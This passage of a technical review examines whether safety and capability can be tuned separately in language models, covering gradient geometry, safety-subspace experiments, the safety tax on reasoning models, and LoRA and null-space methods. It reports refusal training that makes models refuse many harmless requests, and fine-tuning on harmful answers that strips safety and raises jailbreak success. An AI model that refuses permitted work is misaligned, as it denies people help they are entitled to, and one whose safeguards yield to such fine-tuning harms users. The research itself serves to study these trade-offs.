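Suppose a safety gradient and a capability gradient each have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.6. An ordinary safety step of length 1 raises safety by 1. Subtracting 0.6 times the capability gradient leaves capability unchanged but shortens the step to √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. Each unit of length now raises safety by 0.8, so the whole step raises it by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A breeder who selects with fixed strength has to accept the shorter step, but in Young's theory the developer rescales it to length 1, which increases the safety gain to 0.8.

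The difference grows with the correlation. At a correlation of 0.95, the breeder keeps less than 10 per cent of the response, while a developer who allows a fixed amount of drift keeps 31 per cent. The breeder's result applies to an engineer who subtracts the capability component and leaves the step size unchanged, whereas the case Young describes applies if the engineer keeps training until the model has drifted by a set amount.

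A measured cosine also depends on the space it is measured in. Young's directions lie in representation space, while the gradients in JJᵀ lie in weight space. Two directions at right angles in a representation can have overlapping gradients in the weights if weight changes move the representation much more easily in some directions than in others. The angles agree in general only if the weights can move the representation equally easily in every direction, which is not guaranteed. Young acknowledges a related gap, that one change to the weights shifts the representation differently for each input, while the theory uses the average shift. The theory therefore suits average benchmark scores better than attacks that search for a single prompt on which safety fails.

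### A tax rate without a sign

The tax rate τ is the square of the cosine, so it is the same whether improving capability helps safety or harms it. The table applies Young's frontier to cosines of 0.6 and −0.6, and τ is 0.36 in both cases.

| Change in capability | Largest safety gain, cosine 0.6 | Largest safety gain, cosine −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6B | 0.28B | B |
| 0 | 0.8B | 0.8B |
| 0.6B | B | 0.28B |

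With the positive cosine, the shift that most improves safety also improves capability, whereas with the negative cosine the developer has to give up 0.6B of capability to reach the same level of safety. The two cases give the same result only if capability has to stay exactly the same, which is the only situation where τ alone is enough to describe the tradeoff.

At α = 0, the frontier reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. Young sometimes writes as if all coupling were harmful, saying in the introduction that at α = 0 "the tradeoff is linear and unavoidable" and in the definition of τ that at τ = 1 "any safety gain requires capability loss". Safety gains require an equal loss of capability when the angle is 180 degrees, where τ is also 1. A tax rate of 1 means that safety can't change without changing some capability. Young's wording would be correct if v pointed towards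 harm and training pushed the model away from it, but Young defines a safety gain as movement along v.

The paper's own "negative tax" corollary contradicts the pessimistic wording. Under this corollary, improving capability can help safety if the two directions are sufficiently aligned. With a cosine of 0.6, any rise in capability of less than 0.96B permits a larger safety gain than leaving capability unchanged. Beyond 0.96B, the capability gain uses so much of the budget that the possible safety gain is smaller.

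The missing sign matters for Young's prediction that the capabilities with the highest tax rates will degrade the most under safety training. If training moves the representation straight along v, the definitions imply that each capability changes by B times its cosine with safety. A capability with a cosine of 0.6 should therefore improve by 0.6B, and one with a cosine of −0.6 should fall by 0.6B, but τ would give both the same rank. Ranking capabilities by the cosine itself would fix the prediction and take the same measurements.

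Some engineers already keep the sign when they compare gradients. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) compares the gradients for safety and general usefulness in each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text. Its conflict score is (1 − cosine)/2, which gives 0.2 for a cosine of 0.6 and 0.8 for a cosine of −0.6. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports a negative inner product between the gradients for a user's task and a safety objective in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps, but not in the rest, so the sign can change within a single training run.

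Young also considers two safety aims that conflict, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, and concludes that holding a capability fixed can improve the trade-off between them. Suppose the aims have a cosine of −0.3 with each other, and cosines of 0.6 and −0.6 with reasoning. With reasoning fixed, the formula for a partial correlation gives (−0.3 + 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.09, so the conflict seems to disappear. However, the formula measures each aim against its own maximum, and fixing reasoning lowers both maximums to 0.8B. The largest gain that the two aims can share equally is 0.59B with or without the restriction. The restriction may help a developer find a good compromise, but it can't improve on the best one, because any shift that leaves reasoning fixed is also available without the restriction.

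### Overlap that larger models might remove

Young divides the tax rate into a part that remains in a network of any size and a part that arises from crowding. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so some unrelated concepts must point in partly overlapping directions. In a larger representation they have more room. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/d, so m′ capabilities with no real connection to safety add about m′/d to the tax rate:

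τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

With 40 unrelated capabilities in 4,000 dimensions, crowding contributes 0.01 to the tax rate. If nothing else contributed, the tax-free gain would be 0.995B, and crowding would hardly matter. Doubling the dimensions would halve the contribution, unless the larger model also had twice as many capabilities to protect. With 2,000 capabilities in the same 4,000 dimensions, crowding would contribute 0.5.

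The irreducible part, τ₀, comes from overlap in the tasks themselves. Young's main example is persuasive writing, which requires modeling the reader's beliefs, choosing emotional framing and anticipating objections. Manipulation requires the same skills. Knowledge of chemistry may also help with both legitimate and dangerous synthesis. If the overlap is a property of the task, a larger model will have it too.

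Researchers could test the theory by training a family of models with increasing d on the same data, estimating the directions for safety and for each task, and plotting each task's tax rate against d. Young expects the rates for arithmetic and translation to fall in proportion to 1/d, and the rates for persuasive writing and chemistry to level off above zero. The paper reports no such experiment. It shows that several earlier results fit the geometry, but says that many other models would fit them as well.

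The test would be hard to interpret. In 4,000 dimensions, a single unrelated capability should have a tax rate of about 0.00025, which is a cosine of 0.016, and small errors in estimating either direction could hide it. A falling curve would also be ambiguous, because if the researchers' method for finding a capability's direction returned only noise, its squared cosine with safety would still average 1/d and fall as models grew. They would have to show separately that moving the representation along the estimated direction changes the capability. A plateau would be more informative, but the researchers would need the sign of the cosine to tell whether the lasting overlap made safety harder or easier to achieve. The 1/d rule also assumes that unrelated capabilities point in random directions, whereas training arranges them in some structure, as Young concedes.

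### Where the analogy fails

A G-matrix describes inherited differences among individuals, but a network in training is a single individual. JJᵀ measures how sensitive its behaviours are to its weights. If there were a population of copies of the network whose weights differed by small, independent random amounts with variance σ², the covariance matrix of their behaviours would be roughly σ²JJᵀ.

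Some learning algorithms do maintain such a population. Evolution strategies draw many candidate settings of the weights from a bell-shaped distribution and move the average towards the candidates that perform best. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (Ridenhour, 2026) shows that with a large sample this average follows the breeder's equation, with the spread of the candidates acting as G. If the spread collapses too quickly in some direction, the average can stall before it reaches the optimum, much as a population stops responding to selection when it runs out of genetic variation.

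Gradient descent can move every weight with a non-zero slope at every step, so it does not depend on a limited supply of variation as selection does. In real populations, according to Vanchurin, genetic variation often has only about a hundred effective dimensions in a genome with around a billion positions. A network also has nothing like linkage, so all the coupling in JJᵀ comes from weights that affect both behaviours, as in pleiotropy.

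The number of weights also makes a complete block less likely. Suppose a developer wants to protect 100 measured capabilities in a network with 8 billion weights. Some small step will improve safety without changing any of them unless the safety gradient lies exactly within the 100-dimensional subspace that their gradients span. That would be a remarkable coincidence, although the gradient could lie so close to the subspace that such a step would improve safety very little for its size. If "capability" means every answer to every prompt, however, separation is impossible, because there are far more possible prompts than weights and any change that matters must alter some answer.

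The choice of optimiser also matters. Frank points out that the designer chooses the matrix in machine learning, whereas natural processes set it in evolution. Adam divides each weight's slope by that slope's recent typical size. In the two-weight network the safety gradient is (1, −2), so Adam, given only safety data, would move w₁ and w₂ by equal amounts in opposite directions. This would leave M unchanged, while plain gradient descent lowers it. Adam preserves M here only by coincidence. If M were 2w₁ + w₂, plain gradient descent on safety would leave it unchanged and Adam would raise it.

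The Jacobian changes as the weights move, so the matrix may differ between the first step and the thousandth. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that the kernel can change during training, but that Ren and Sutherland found the relative influence of one example on others to be roughly stable during fine-tuning. Stability is easier to maintain if the weights stay near their starting values. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty for moving away from those values. They prove that the penalty limits how far the weights can move, whereas their bound without it grows for as long as training continues. They also derive a limit on the gap between the real model and its straight-line approximation. Too strong a penalty can prevent the model from learning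 its new task, and earlier work had found that ordinary fine-tuning does not always stay close to the approximation. Biologists have a similar problem because G changes over the generations, but a network has the further complication of curvature.

The most useful difference for a developer is that engineers can act on the weights directly. A breeder can select for any mixture of egg size and body size, but short of gene editing she can't decide which genes will respond. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that applies the SAVeR² correction in reverse. It removes whatever part of a user's task gradient opposes safety, then adds some of the safety gradient. Removing that part amounts to adding just enough pressure on safety to hold it still, as a breeder does with counter-selection. But the engineer can calculate the right amount at each step, whereas a breeder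 has to estimate it from relatives.

Engineers can also choose which weights may change, an option with no counterpart in selection on traits. Null-space training and LoRA both restrict the update in this general way. The choice can greatly alter the coupling. In the two-weight network, the cosine between skill at equations and recognition of harm is −0.32 when both weights can change. Training only w₁ raises the cosine to 1, so the two behaviours improve together, while training only w₂ lowers it to −1, so any gain in one comes with a loss in the other.

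## The case that safety and capability cannot be tuned separately

Researchers who think safety and capability are inseparable say nobody has found a separate place for safety in the weights. Several methods of protecting a model during fine-tuning assume that such a place exists, so that engineers can find it and keep later training out of it while adding skills elsewhere. These researchers think safety training instead moves the weights along directions in which any training is effective. Blocking those directions would then hamper learning in general, and leaving them open would let later training remove safety as easily as it adds skill.

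Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest test of this view in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (ICLR 2026). They ran four experiments on five open models, two Llama and three Qwen, with about 1 to 7 billion weights each, and concluded that safety is "highly entangled with the general learning components of the model".

### A candidate safety subspace

Companies often release both a base model, which has had only pretraining, and an aligned model, which has also been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Ponkshe and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's. They call the difference the alignment update. It contains one matrix of changes for each weight matrix in the network.

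They then applied singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers and by a size. The columns of the k largest patterns form a matrix U and span the candidate safety subspace. Multiplying a later update by UUᵀ gives the part of the update that lies in the subspace, and subtracting that part leaves the rest.

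Suppose the alignment update to a small matrix has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Its largest pattern lies entirely in the first row, so with k = 1 the projection keeps the first row of any later update and deletes the second. If fine-tuning changes the matrix by (2, 1) and (4, 0), only (2, 1) remains. Its squares add up to 5, out of 21 for the whole update, so the subspace holds 24 per cent of what Ponkshe and colleagues call the update's energy. (Young's tax rate is a squared share of the same kind.)

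Keeping only part of an update weakens it, no matter which part is kept, so the experiments needed controls. One control uses k random patterns from the alignment update instead of the k largest, to test whether the largest ones are special. The other takes its directions from a matrix of random numbers, to test whether the alignment update matters at all.

Because an aligned model has learned much besides safety, Ponkshe and colleagues built a second set of subspaces by fine-tuning base models only on the safe answers in BeaverTails, a collection of questions with harmful and harmless answers. With this training, Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score fell only from 4.27 to 3.54 on a scale from 1 (least harmful) to 5, while Meta's aligned version scored 1.74. A subspace taken from such weak safety training may be weak evidence of where safety lies.

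### Keeping only part of an update

In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned copies of each aligned model on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers. The share of each update's energy that lay in the alignment directions rose in proportion to the number of directions, at the same rate for both updates and for the random controls. By this measure, neither update was closer to the alignment directions than expected by chance. If those directions were specific to safety, they should have held more of the harmful update than of the mathematical one.

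The alignment directions had stronger effects than random ones. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics problems and harmfulness on the five-point scale. "Top quarter" means the researchers kept only the part of the update in the largest alignment directions, at a setting of 0.25, and "random quarter" means they used the random matrix at the same setting.

| Model | Accuracy before → after full update | Top quarter | Random quarter | Harmfulness before → after full update | Top quarter | Random quarter |
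|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

In the two smallest models, the alignment directions accounted for more of both the mathematical ability and the harmful behaviour than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that a network's behaviour is most sensitive to these directions, whatever the training is for.

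The three larger models fit this account less well. In Llama-2 7B, the alignment directions accounted for 36 per cent of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 10 per cent for random directions, but the figures for mathematics were 40 and 30 per cent. In Qwen-2.5 7B, they accounted for more of the harm and none of the gain in mathematics. A difference of 0.01 in accuracy is only about 13 questions and may be noise, but the gap in harmfulness is what one would expect if the alignment directions affected safety more than mathematics.

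The second experiment imitates a company that fine-tunes a model on data with some harmful material mixed in. Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful answers, then tried to remove the harm from the resulting update. Training on the mixture raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5 7B from 0.74 to 0.81 and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96. At a setting of one half, accuracy fell back to 0.75 and harmfulness to 1.60. A random half gave 0.75 and 1.48, so the alignment directions were no better than random ones at separating accuracy from harmfulness. In Llama-2 7B, the mixture raised accuracy from 0.20 to 0.30 and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08, and both kinds of cut gave 0.25 and 2.15.

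Ponkshe and colleagues describe the experiment as removing the alignment directions, but they caption the scores as projection onto those directions, and the scores rise with the setting. The setting is therefore best read as the share of directions kept. On that reading, the alignment half of the Qwen update was more harmful than a random half for the same accuracy, which again hints at some selectivity. A setting of one half does not keep half of the update, however. Even at 0.99, Qwen-2.5 7B reached only 0.78 and 1.67, probably because a matrix with more rows than columns has too few patterns to cover all its rows, so the projection always loses part of the update.

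Several checks support the main result. Projecting a single layer at a time separated safety and capability no better. The pattern was the same in a Llama model that the researchers had made safer by another method, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed in the two Qwen models they checked, so filtering reduced the mathematical gains from the update rather than what the models already knew.

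### Overlap between updates and between activations

Even if the alignment directions are not special, some other set of directions might be. The third experiment tested this by comparing the main directions of the updates from alignment, training on mathematics and training on harmful answers. Overlap is 0 when two subspaces are at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. Two random 40-dimensional subspaces of a 4,000-dimensional space would score about 0.01.

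If there were a shared safety subspace, the updates from alignment, which adds safety, and harmful training, which removes it, should overlap the most. But in every layer of every model, another pair overlapped more, usually mathematics and harmful training. This overlap may have nothing to do with safety, since both of those updates started from the same aligned model and used the same short training recipe, while the companies' alignment training was much longer. However, that doesn't explain the results for the models that Ponkshe and colleagues safety-tuned themselves, where mathematics and safety training overlapped the most.

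The fourth experiment examined activations, the numbers that make up a representation, instead of weights. The researchers gave the models 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful collections, and recorded the activations at the last token of each answer. The activations from all three sets overlapped more than would be expected by chance. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics set, which they should have done if harmful prompts had a region of their own.

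High overlap between the subspaces of two sets of prompts does not show that the network fails to distinguish them. Two crowds on opposite sides of a line across a field occupy the same two dimensions, so their subspaces overlap completely, but anyone can tell which crowd a person belongs to. The overlap result is therefore compatible with that of Cao and colleagues, whose simple classifier separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. The two experiments also read the activations at different points, since Cao and colleagues read them at the end of the request.

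### When filtering fails

Ponkshe and colleagues tested filtering an update, but not searching for a better one. In the two-weight network described earlier, skill at equations was M = w₁ + w₂ and recognition of harmful requests was H = w₁ − 2w₂. Suppose careless training raises w₂ by 0.3 and leaves w₁ unchanged. M rises by 0.3 and H falls by 0.6. Keeping half of this update halves both effects, and any other fraction also scales them equally, because the update changes only one weight. Yet raising w₁ by 0.2 and w₂ by 0.1 also raises M by 0.3 and leaves H unchanged. Filtering the first update could not produce this one, because the first did not change w₁.

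Safety updates that do little harm to capability may still exist, even though the attempt to remove the capability loss from a mixed update failed, and other researchers report some. The failure is evidence against methods that train first and filter later, if they rely on directions taken from the alignment update.

The experiments also cover a narrow range. Ponkshe and colleagues looked only for linear subspaces, as they acknowledge, and a boundary between safety and skill could be curved. Their largest models have 7 billion weights, and their only useful task was mathematics, which on the surface has little in common with harmful requests. The overlap with harm might be far greater for persuasive writing and smaller for translation.

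They also accept that researchers can often find a direction in one model's activations that turns refusal on or off. But they dispute the stronger claim that there is a stable subspace that encodes only safety and survives further training. Methods that protect such a subspace during fine-tuning depend on this claim.

### Safety regions that change with the data

Other researchers have tried to locate safety in particular weights, neurons or layers. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested four published methods for finding such a "safety region". If the region is a real feature of the model, a method should find roughly the same one whichever harmful questions it is given. They ran each method on ten sets of questions, then divided the number of components in all ten regions by the number in at least one, so identical regions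 would score 1.

Three of the methods mostly scored between 0.28 and 0.72, and Li and colleagues could not get the fourth to identify a unique set of layers. Removing the components that also mattered for harmless requests lowered the scores further. For a method that selects neurons, the score in Llama-2 7B dropped from 0.62 to 0.16. Li and colleagues see this as persistent entanglement, which they expect because a model has to process a request's meaning before it can refuse it.

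The score is strict, however, and even the lower scores are compatible with a large stable core. Suppose that 80 per cent of each region is common to all ten and the other 20 per cent is unique to that region. Together the ten regions then cover 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8 times the size of one, so the score is 0.8/2.8, or 0.29. The choice of questions still affected which regions the methods found. For the neuron method in a Llama-3 model, nine question sets from one source gave similar regions, but adding a tenth from another source cut the overlap by nearly a quarter. Li and colleagues present their result as evidence about how consistent the methods are, not about whether protecting the regions works.

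Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, accept that safety is spread over many individual weights but attribute this to the choice of coordinates. A position on a diagonal road takes two coordinates to describe, north and east, but only one if the map's axes are turned to line up with the road. Kim and colleagues rotated each weight matrix to match the activations that safety examples produce, then froze the coefficients to which the safety loss was most sensitive.

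They tried this on a safety-tuned Llama-2 7B and averaged its safety score over four kinds of attack, where lower is better. Ordinary fine-tuning left the model at 53.8. Freezing half of its individual weights brought the score down to 18.4, and freezing only 10 per cent of the rotated coefficients brought it to 14.7. Ponkshe and colleagues had also used rotated directions, but ranked each one by how far alignment training had moved the weights along it. A direction can be important for safety even if alignment training hardly moved the weights along it, which may be one reason their filter failed.

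### Two ways to restrain fine-tuning

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses proofs to study how a developer can teach an aligned model a new task while keeping it safe. The developer can either add safety data to the training or limit how far the weights move.

With added safety data, the developer minimises

task loss + λ × safety loss

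where λ sets the weight on safety. The original safety data is often unavailable, so the developer may have to use a substitute. Chen and colleagues define the safety gap as the amount by which the loss on the original safety data exceeds its minimum, and the capability gap in the same way for the task data.

They prove that the safety gap is no larger than a sum of terms. One shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, and the others depend on how much the substitute differs from the original data in its prompts and answers. They also prove that

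capability gap ≤ λ × Σ D(x) × KL(x)

The sum covers only the prompts x that occur in both the safety data and the task data. D(x) is the frequency of x in the safety data, and KL(x), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the safety answers differ from the task answers. The capability gap is at most 0.1 if λ is 0.5, shared prompts make up a tenth of the safety data, and the divergence on each is 2.

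The substitute data should therefore resemble the original safety data but share as few prompts as possible with the task data, unless the answers to those prompts are the same in both.

If the task and safety data share no prompts, the limit on the capability gap is zero for any λ. The developer could then put any amount of weight on safety without losing capability, so there would be no fundamental trade-off. The proof compares the trained model with a hypothetical one that gives the task answer to every task prompt and the safe answer to every other prompt. This requires a single setting of the weights that produces all those answers. Whether such a setting exists is the point in dispute, and the stated assumptions do not guarantee it.

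The second approach keeps the weights within a distance ε of the aligned model. Chen and colleagues prove that the safety gap grows by at most L × ε, where L is the maximum rate at which the safety loss can change near that model. They also prove that the task loss falls by at least the squared length of its gradient divided by 2L′, where L′ measures how quickly that gradient changes. This improvement is guaranteed only if ε is large enough to allow the step length used in the proof. Neither result accounts for the angle between the safety and task gradients, so the safety limit covers the worst direction even if training moves in a harmless one.

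All four theorems set upper limits on the gaps, so they guarantee that the damage will not exceed some amount. Showing that safety and capability cannot be tuned separately would require a lower limit, a proof that some damage must occur, which Chen and colleagues do not give.

Their experiments, on Llama-2 7B, test the role of similarity more than they test safety. The "safety" data is Orca, a general collection of instructions with answers from GPT-4, and the researchers measured the loss on that data instead of the response to harmful requests. Alpaca's instructions were a better substitute for Orca when the answers came from GPT-4 than when they came from an older OpenAI model. Fine-tuning on code changes, which have little in common with Orca's prompts, left a smaller capability gap than fine-tuning on Alpaca. The contrast Cao and colleagues found between Alpaca and school mathematics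 fits this pattern. Limiting how far the weights could move helped preserve performance on Orca, but the model learned less of the new task than it did with mixed-in data.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

The oldest evidence for a trade-off, the drop in GPT-3's test scores after training on human preferences, is now dated. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of such losses, which covered translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models was the most successful way they found to reduce the losses.

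Huang and colleagues found larger losses in reasoning models, and these resulted directly from training the models to refuse. They trained all of each model's weights on 1,000 safety examples, making five passes through the data. With DirectRefusal, the dataset of short, fixed refusals, training took ten minutes on eight processors, and s1.1-32B went from 12 correct answers to 4 on a set of 30 competition problems.

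Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other 32-billion-weight reasoning models, using a test of graduate-level science.

| Model and safety data | Science accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 version, before | 55.6 | 50.7 |
| with DirectRefusal | 40.4 | 6.3 |
| with SafeChain | 54.5 | 42.1 |
| LIMO, before | 49.5 | 29.5 |
| with DirectRefusal | 34.9 | 1.2 |
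| with SafeChain | 41.4 | 30.5 |

DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. SafeChain, whose examples contain long reasoning, lowered LIMO's score by 8 points with no safety gain in return, which suggests that the loss depends on something other than the amount of safety gained. All three models come from the same Qwen base model, so they are not fully independent cases.

Huang and colleagues had suspected that safety data does less damage when it resembles the model's own output. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by having the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training it on them. Their model, s1.1-7B, initially averaged 57.8 per cent accuracy on reasoning and responded safely to 38.3 per cent of harmful prompts.

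| Safety data | Reasoning accuracy, original data (%) | Reasoning accuracy, rewritten data (%) | Safe responses, original data (%) | Safe responses, rewritten data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

With DirectRefusal, the rewriting recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy, while safety fell by 3 points. Most of the accuracy loss evidently came from the wording and format of the examples rather than from safety itself. With STAR-1, a dataset of longer reasoning about safety rules, the rewriting recovered only a fifth. Across the three datasets, 9 to 16 points of loss remained, which a defender of the view that safety and capability are inseparable can still cite. The loss disappeared in another run that combined rewritten data with a form of LoRA, although that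 form of LoRA had no effect on refusals when the data was not rewritten. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also has the model generate its own safety data, and reports reasoning scores comparable to those of a training method that needs more compute.

Safety training that better preserves reasoning scores may still make a model refuse more harmless requests. Xie and colleagues found that ten DirectRefusal examples raised safe responses from 38.3 to 89.3 per cent, but the model then refused about half of a set of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. Sun and colleagues' method, which corrects the safety step whenever it conflicts with reasoning, left a 7-billion-weight model's average on mathematics, coding and knowledge almost unchanged, at 64.8 compared with 65.5. But the model's rate of refusing harmless requests rose from 4.7 to 47.7 per cent. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced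 that to 22.3 per cent but made the model slightly less safe. The mathematics and coding tests contain no such requests, so they would not have detected the increase in refusals.

Interference between weight updates may also explain only part of why reasoning models are less safe to begin with. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four Qwen3 models that can answer either directly or after written reasoning. Switching the reasoning on changes no weights, but it raised the rate of unsafe final answers at every size, from 31.7 to 40.8 per cent in the model with 1.7 billion weights and from 18.3 to 20.0 per cent in the one with 8 billion. Some of the rise in harmful answers that Huang and colleagues saw after reasoning training may therefore come from the reasoning itself, and protecting the weights behind refusal would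 not prevent that part of the rise.

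## The case that they can, if each update is chosen with care

Ponkshe and colleagues experimented with filtering an update that training had already produced. Researchers who think safety and capability can be tuned separately try to choose a better update from the start. They have many options because weight space has so many dimensions. In the earlier example of 100 protected capabilities and 8 billion weights, a safety gradient that pointed in a random direction would have only about one part in 80 million of its squared length within the protected subspace, and removing that part would barely change the gradient.

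Real gradients are not random, and safety and skill use many of the same weights. The argument from dimensions therefore shows only that a harmless safety update is possible. Experiments have to determine whether training can find one and how much safety it adds.

### Refusal training with LoRA

The simplest way to restrict an update is LoRA, which limits the change to each weight matrix to a few patterns. Mou and colleagues trained three models on about 4,000 disguised harmful requests, each paired with a safe answer. The requests cover nine kinds of harm and 15 kinds of jailbreak. The table compares full fine-tuning with LoRA on this safety data alone. WildJailbreak is a set of jailbreak prompts the models had not seen in training, and MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

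| Model and training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed (%) | MATH-500 (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.05 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 60.4 | 67.2 |
| LoRA | 7.80 | 70.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 18.30 | 45.8 | 54.5 |
| full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 32.6 | 9.3 |
| LoRA | 0.45 | 45.6 | 53.5 |
| Mistral-7B, before | 56.70 | 10.0 | 56.8 |
| full fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.4 | 6.3 |
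| LoRA | 7.15 | 12.6 | 53.4 |

LoRA made Qwen somewhat less safe, but two other results suggest that it is not just a milder form of the same training. When Mou and colleagues mixed 12,000 general examples into full fine-tuning, Qwen's attack rate was 16.25 per cent and its mathematics score was 61.4. Full fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers gave an attack rate of 15.95 per cent and a mathematics score of 66.4. LoRA did better than either method on both measures.

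The method worked less well on Mistral, where it lowered MMLU by more than 3 points and the average grade for open-ended conversation from 6.55 to 6.20 out of 10. The separation was no easier in a larger Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Its attack rate fell from 29.55 to 6.10 per cent, but it lost 3.8 points on MATH-500, compared with 1 point for the 7-billion-weight version.

The MMLU scores after full fine-tuning are too low to reflect lost knowledge alone. Each question on this knowledge test has four options, so a model that knew nothing and guessed would score about 25 per cent. Llama scored 9.3 and Mistral 6.3. When Mou and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models often refused harmless questions. Their scoring also counts an answer as correct only if it begins with the right option. Full fine-tuning on the mixed data raised Llama's score to 63.4, nearly 9 points above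 the original model's, probably more by improving the format of its answers than by adding knowledge. Much of the knowledge that full fine-tuning seemed to destroy may therefore still have been in the weights. The developer would then need to correct when the model refuses, rather than teach it the subjects again.

LoRA also worked when training was done in stages. Mou and colleagues divided the 15 kinds of jailbreak into three groups and trained on them in three rounds, as a company might when it discovers new attacks. Llama's attack success rate fell from 18.3 to 10.8, then 5.75, then 1.5 per cent. Its mathematics score ended where it began, and its conversation grade fell from 7.43 to 7.16.

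### What the similarity measure can explain

LoRA had the smaller loss even though it changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers. Mou and colleagues attribute its advantage to the direction of the change rather than its size. A weight matrix responds strongly to some input patterns and weakly to others, and singular value decomposition ranks the patterns by the strength of that response. For each matrix, Mou and colleagues calculated the cosine between each of the original's eight strongest patterns and each of the safety update's eight strongest, and used the largest of the 64 values as the similarity between update and model. This similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

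Chance alone would produce values not far below 0.1. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the largest of 64 cosines between random directions is about 0.04. Mou and colleagues report the five highest values in each model, and the highest across about 200 matrices would be about 0.06 by chance. LoRA's update is therefore little better than a random update at avoiding the model's strongest patterns. The figure for full fine-tuning is the surprising one, because training all the weights concentrates much of the change on patterns to which the model already responds most.

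Mou and colleagues conclude that LoRA builds a safety subspace nearly at right angles to the model's own. Their measure covers only eight patterns out of thousands, which is too few to support that claim. Suppose an original matrix has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and a safety update has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 0.5). If the measure compares only the strongest pattern of each, the similarity is zero. But the original matrix also uses the second input, and the update changes the output for any mathematics problem in which that input is not zero. Most weight matrices respond at least slightly to every input direction, so an update to one of them can't avoid all the patterns the model uses.

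Mou and colleagues' measurements of internal activity are better evidence. They gave the models ordinary instructions and jailbreaks, and measured how far training had shifted each layer's activity at the last token. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA shifted it less on the ordinary instructions and more on the jailbreaks, as a developer would want. They also trained LoRA additions for finance and for code on Llama-3.1-8B. Both harmed general performance more than the safety addition did, so safety may be easier to add separately than some ordinary skills.

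LoRA does not guarantee any of this. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reports LoRA runs on the same Llama model with 10,000 safety examples and a learning rate, or step size, ten times as large as Mou and colleagues used. After training on safe answers and then on preference pairs, the model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, dropped from 67.3 to 16.8. Full fine-tuning in the same two stages left it at 43.3. The datasets also differed, so the larger steps may not be the only cause. But LoRA limits only the number of patterns in an update and does not prevent them from affecting a particular skill.

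### Updates that general text cannot detect

A developer can look directly for weight changes that have no effect on the numbers passing through the network when it reads general text. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026.

They begin by giving the original model 1,000 texts about common sense, mathematics and code. For each weight matrix W, they collect the list of numbers that reaches it at every token and make each list a column of a capability matrix, K. The product WK then contains everything that W passes on while the model reads those texts. If safety training changes W by Δ, the output becomes

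(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK

The output stays the same if ΔK = 0. The changes with this property form the null space of K.

Suppose general text only produces inputs in which the third of three numbers is zero, such as (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). If one row of the safety gradient is (0.4, −0.2, 0.5), the method keeps only (0, 0, 0.5). This update doesn't change the output on general text, because the 0.5 is multiplied by zero. If a jailbreak produces the input (1, 0, 2), the update still changes the output by 1 for each unit of step size, so the model can learn to treat the jailbreak differently.

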